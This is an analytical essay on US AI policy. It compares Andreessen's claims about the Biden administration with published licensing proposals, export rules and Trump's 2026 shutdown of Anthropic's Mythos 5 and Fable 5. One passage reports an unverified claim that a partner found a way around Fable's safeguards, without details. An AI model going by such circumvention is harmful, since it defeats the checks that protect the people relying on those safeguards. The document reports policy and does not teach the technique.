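Most of what the Biden administration published about AI suggests that it did not plan to leave the industry to two or three companies. TechCrunch wrote in December 2024 that the government's public measures had been less drastic than those Andreessen recalled. But he could cite several serious licensing proposals, and officials were also building closer ties with the largest developers.

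### Licensing and the few-companies claim

To confine AI to two or three companies, the government would have needed a licensing law, not just an executive order, and an agency willing to reject most applicants. The legal site Just Security argued in 2026 that the Trump administration could not lawfully impose mandatory licensing without authority from an existing or new statute, and Biden faced the same limit.

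Andreessen's best evidence is that influential people were openly asking for such a law. In May 2023, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license models above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licenses. Microsoft made a similar proposal that month that also covered data centers. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed an independent body to license sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4. OpenAI and Microsoft were well placed to get a license, so suspicions of regulatory capture were reasonable. IBM, whose representative testified alongside Altman, preferred to regulate particular uses of AI.

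Two more proposals appeared shortly before the May 2024 meetings. In March the consultancy Gladstone AI published a report that the State Department had commissioned but did not endorse. It recommended a legal cap on training compute, government permission for large training runs below the cap, and urgent consideration of a ban on publishing the weights of powerful models. In April four senators, led by Mitt Romney, outlined a plan to require a license before developers released certain models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Executive Order 14110. An official who had read these proposals could easily have told Andreessen that licensing was coming.

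But none of them came from the White House or became law, and none would have left only two or three companies. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and xAI were all training large models by mid-2024, so the agency would have had to refuse at least three of them to leave so few. The cost of applying would not have driven them out, because even a $10 million application would have added only about 7% to the roughly $140 million cost of a training run using 10^26 operations. When the Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024, it estimated that up to 15 companies would have to report.

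### Startups and open-weight models

Shutting out startups would also have meant restricting the open-weight models that many of them build on. On 30 July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of Raimondo's Commerce Department, advised against such restrictions because it found too little evidence of danger to justify them. It recommended that the government keep monitoring the models so that it could act if the risks grew.

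This is the strongest published evidence against Andreessen on open source, but it came more than two months after the May meetings and two weeks after he endorsed Trump. Officials may have softened their position in the meantime, perhaps partly because of complaints like his. Still, the agency had asked for public comments in February, and anyone at the White House who told him in May that the days of releasing code freely were over was describing a decision the government had not made.

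The Federal Trade Commission also favored open models. Its staff wrote on 10 July 2024 that open models could increase competition and lower costs, and its chair, Lina Khan, made the same case to startup founders later that month. Both statements came after the meetings. In January 2024, before the meetings, the commission had opened an inquiry into the big technology companies' investments in OpenAI and Anthropic, which fits poorly with a plan to favor those companies. But the commission was independent of the White House, so its actions are weak evidence of what Biden's aides wanted.

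The National Science Foundation launched a pilot programme in January 2024 to give researchers computing power, data and models, and announced the first 35 projects in early May. This fits badly with a wish to confine AI to a few companies. But the programme was small. Nvidia's contribution, one of the largest, was worth $30 million, about a fifth of the cost of a single training run at the order's threshold. The programme also mainly served academics, and a government could pay for university research and still want only three companies to sell frontier models.

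### Government control of the large developers

Government control of AI companies would require something like ownership, a veto over their products or the power to direct their work. Biden's officials mostly asked for access and information. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the AI Safety Institute examine their models before and after release. The agreements were voluntary and did not stop other companies from releasing models, though Andreessen's supporters could note that exactly two companies were involved.

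In his National Security Memorandum of 24 October 2024, Biden made the institute the government's main contact for AI developers and told it to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. He also made foreign spying on American AI a top intelligence priority and ordered agencies to help developers protect themselves. This is the closest published policy comes to the "government cocoon" that Andreessen described to Weiss. However, in the same memorandum Biden called for competition in AI and for simpler procurement, so that companies without experienced contracting teams could bid for government work.

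The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025 during Biden's last full week in office, went further. It mainly limited exports of advanced chips worldwide, but it also required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for close allies. A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private. The department did not restrict published weights, judging that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, so each advance in open models would have exempted more closed ones.

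The controls on model weights would have applied to companies such as OpenAI but not to developers who gave their models away, which is nearly the opposite of what Andreessen says he heard. The chip limits did favor large companies in one respect, because a company could get blanket permission to build data centers abroad, which suited Microsoft, Google and Amazon better than a startup. The department under Trump rescinded the rule in May 2025, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, so how it would have worked in practice is unknown.

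### Could the government classify mathematics?

The government could not classify the mathematics of AI at will. The executive order that governs ordinary classification lets officials classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. The equations behind language models are in thousands of public papers, and private companies did most of the recent work.

Nuclear information is the main exception. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress created a category of information called "restricted data", which under the 1954 version covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. This information is secret unless the government declassifies it, even if a private citizen works it out without seeing any secret document, a rule lawyers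 call "born secret". The courts have never settled whether the rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government obtained an injunction against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 allows the patent office to forbid an inventor from disclosing an invention if a defense agency considers disclosure a threat to national security. About 6,000 of these secrecy orders are in force. They apply to patent applications, so they would not cover a researcher who posts an idea online without seeking a patent. The government has used the law to restrict applied mathematics at least once. In 1978 it imposed an order on George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had applied to patent an encryption device. It lifted the order within months, after protests.

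Andreessen's claim that "entire areas of physics" disappeared is exaggerated but partly true. American physicists began withholding papers on nuclear fission in 1940, at first voluntarily, and the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed their absence and took it as a sign of a bomb project. The government kept its research on controlled fusion secret from 1951 until 1958, which is probably the best example of a whole field disappearing from public view. But it published an official account of the bomb project's basic physics within days of Hiroshima, and released a great deal of reactor research in 1955. *Restricted Data* (2021), Alex Wellerstein's history of American nuclear secrecy, describes a system that officials and scientists constantly fought over and repeatedly cut back.

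The mathematics usually stayed public. Scientists at Los Alamos developed the Monte Carlo method largely for weapons work. It uses random sampling to solve problems too hard to calculate directly, and two of the scientists published it in 1949. Horowitz's version of the White House conversation, in which the official mentioned only nuclear physics, therefore fits the history better than Andreessen's.

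The Biden administration published no proposal to classify AI mathematics or to extend "born secret" to it. An official who said "we can do that" was overconfident about the law, because either step would almost certainly have required new legislation, and the government would then have had to defend a ban on publication under the First Amendment.

### What published policy cannot settle

These documents cannot show what an official told Andreessen in private. Lawyers and many agencies review a public policy before its release, while an aide in a meeting may give a personal opinion or try to intimidate a difficult visitor. Some policy is also secret. The National Security Memorandum, for example, had a classified annex.

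The Biden administration's published policies cannot show what it would have done in a second term, when Andreessen says officials meant to act, but they can make such a plan seem less likely. The Commerce Department exempted open weights from the Diffusion Rule after Trump had won the election, when Biden's officials no longer had any reason to hide hostility to open models from voters or donors.

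### The Trump administration's actions in 2026

Trump kept his promise to revoke Biden's order, but he began to reconsider federal oversight after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. In May he postponed an order to set up voluntary reporting for advanced models because he did not want to endanger the US lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) attributes the postponement to lobbying.

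The version Trump signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get them. The government would help choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability, whereas Biden's compute threshold was public. Trump's order expressly states that it does not create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

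CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* took this as a sign that the administration still had little interest in regulation. In a statement from his office, *Warner Statement on Trump’s AI Executive Order* (2026), Democratic Senator Mark Warner called the order partly a "rehash" of Biden's.

Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, its two most advanced models. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality.

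Rozenshtein writes that the department had probably sent an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a license requirement on a single company without public notice or comment. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it. Rozenshtein finds the legal basis plausible but doubts that using a model over the internet is an export. This was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy under Biden, told ChinaTalk that the department had regulated exports of models before. He presumably meant the Diffusion Rule, which covered model weights but not customers' ordinary use of them.

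The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, said that a trusted partner had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. On 26 June the government let more than 100 approved companies use Mythos 5 again, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

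On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 partners at the government's request, although Altman said the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", according to RANE (2026). It released the model publicly on 9 July, after the administration approved it. In *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, Stan (2026) called GPT-5.6 the first American frontier model cleared through a government access process.

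### Whether Trump did what Andreessen feared

Adam Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an October analysis for Lawfare, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. The administration had still not published its voluntary framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. Conner had made the full argument in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but that a company that has watched the government shut down a rival's models is unlikely to feel free to refuse a "voluntary" request. Conner works for a think tank close to the Democratic Party, and because he wrote both articles, they are not independent analyses.

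People friendlier to Trump agree with much of it. Dean Ball, who wrote the administration's AI Action Plan, argued in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the June order had really set up involuntary licensing. He thought the security concerns were legitimate, but complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Ball was about to join OpenAI, so he had an interest in clearer rules. The Next Web reported that unnamed AI executives had told Politico the improvised system was more damaging than anything Biden had proposed.

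Techdirt's *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models* (2026) accuses Trump's supporters in venture capital of hypocrisy because some defended the controls on Anthropic and others said nothing. Two weeks later, Techdirt had found no sign that Andreessen or Horowitz regretted their choice of president, and it suggested that they had wanted access to power more than any particular policy. Andreessen now has that access through his seat on the president's science and technology council, which CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)* mentions.

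Andreessen does not seem to have answered the comparison directly. Coinlive described one of his June posts as satire of both sides of the regulation debate, with no single conclusion. Ben Horowitz discussed the push to restrict open models, and what would happen if a few labs came to dominate AI, in the July podcast *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026). The firm's policy staff say on a16z that government should regulate harmful uses of AI and leave model development alone. By that standard, they ought to object to the withdrawal of Fable 5, which stopped harmless uses along with harmful ones.

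Sacks has come closest to a defense, presenting the controls as a last resort against one company that had put its product ahead of safety. In August he still opposed any AI regulator, and Kahn (2026) reported his jibe that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI". Supporting emergency action is consistent with opposing a permanent agency, but the limits on GPT-5.6 weaken this defense because OpenAI had not refused to fix anything.

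The two administrations' policies compare as follows:

| | Biden's published policy | Trump's actions, June to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models taken off the market | None | Two, for up to 19 days |
| Approval before release | Not required | Not required on paper, but OpenAI waited almost two weeks |
| Open-weight models | No restrictions | Left outside the framework |
| Startups | Had to report if they crossed a compute threshold | Could not use GPT-5.6 at first unless they were approved partners |
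| Rules | Mostly public | Framework unpublished |

Trump's actions are much closer to Andreessen's description of government control than anything Biden is known to have done, but they do not match his claim that the government would allow only a few AI companies. Trump's administration restricted two of the leading developers and did not forbid startups to compete with them. It also left open models alone, as Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported. Startups that depended on Fable 5 still lost access to it overnight, and those outside the approved group had to wait for GPT-5.6 while their larger rivals tried it.

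Trump's officials were reacting to models that could already find and exploit software flaws, while Biden's were preparing for abilities that AI might develop. A Harris administration might have responded to Mythos in a similar way, and Conner accepts that another administration could have restricted it. Trump disclaimed licensing on 2 June but forced two models off the market on 12 June, which shows how unreliable a published promise can be. Biden's mild public policies therefore do not prove that his officials would have stayed mild.

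There is also much better evidence of what Trump's officials want. In October, Stan (2026) reported that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, had told The Information under his own name that export controls can keep AI labs in line. Andreessen has produced no comparable statement from a Biden official.
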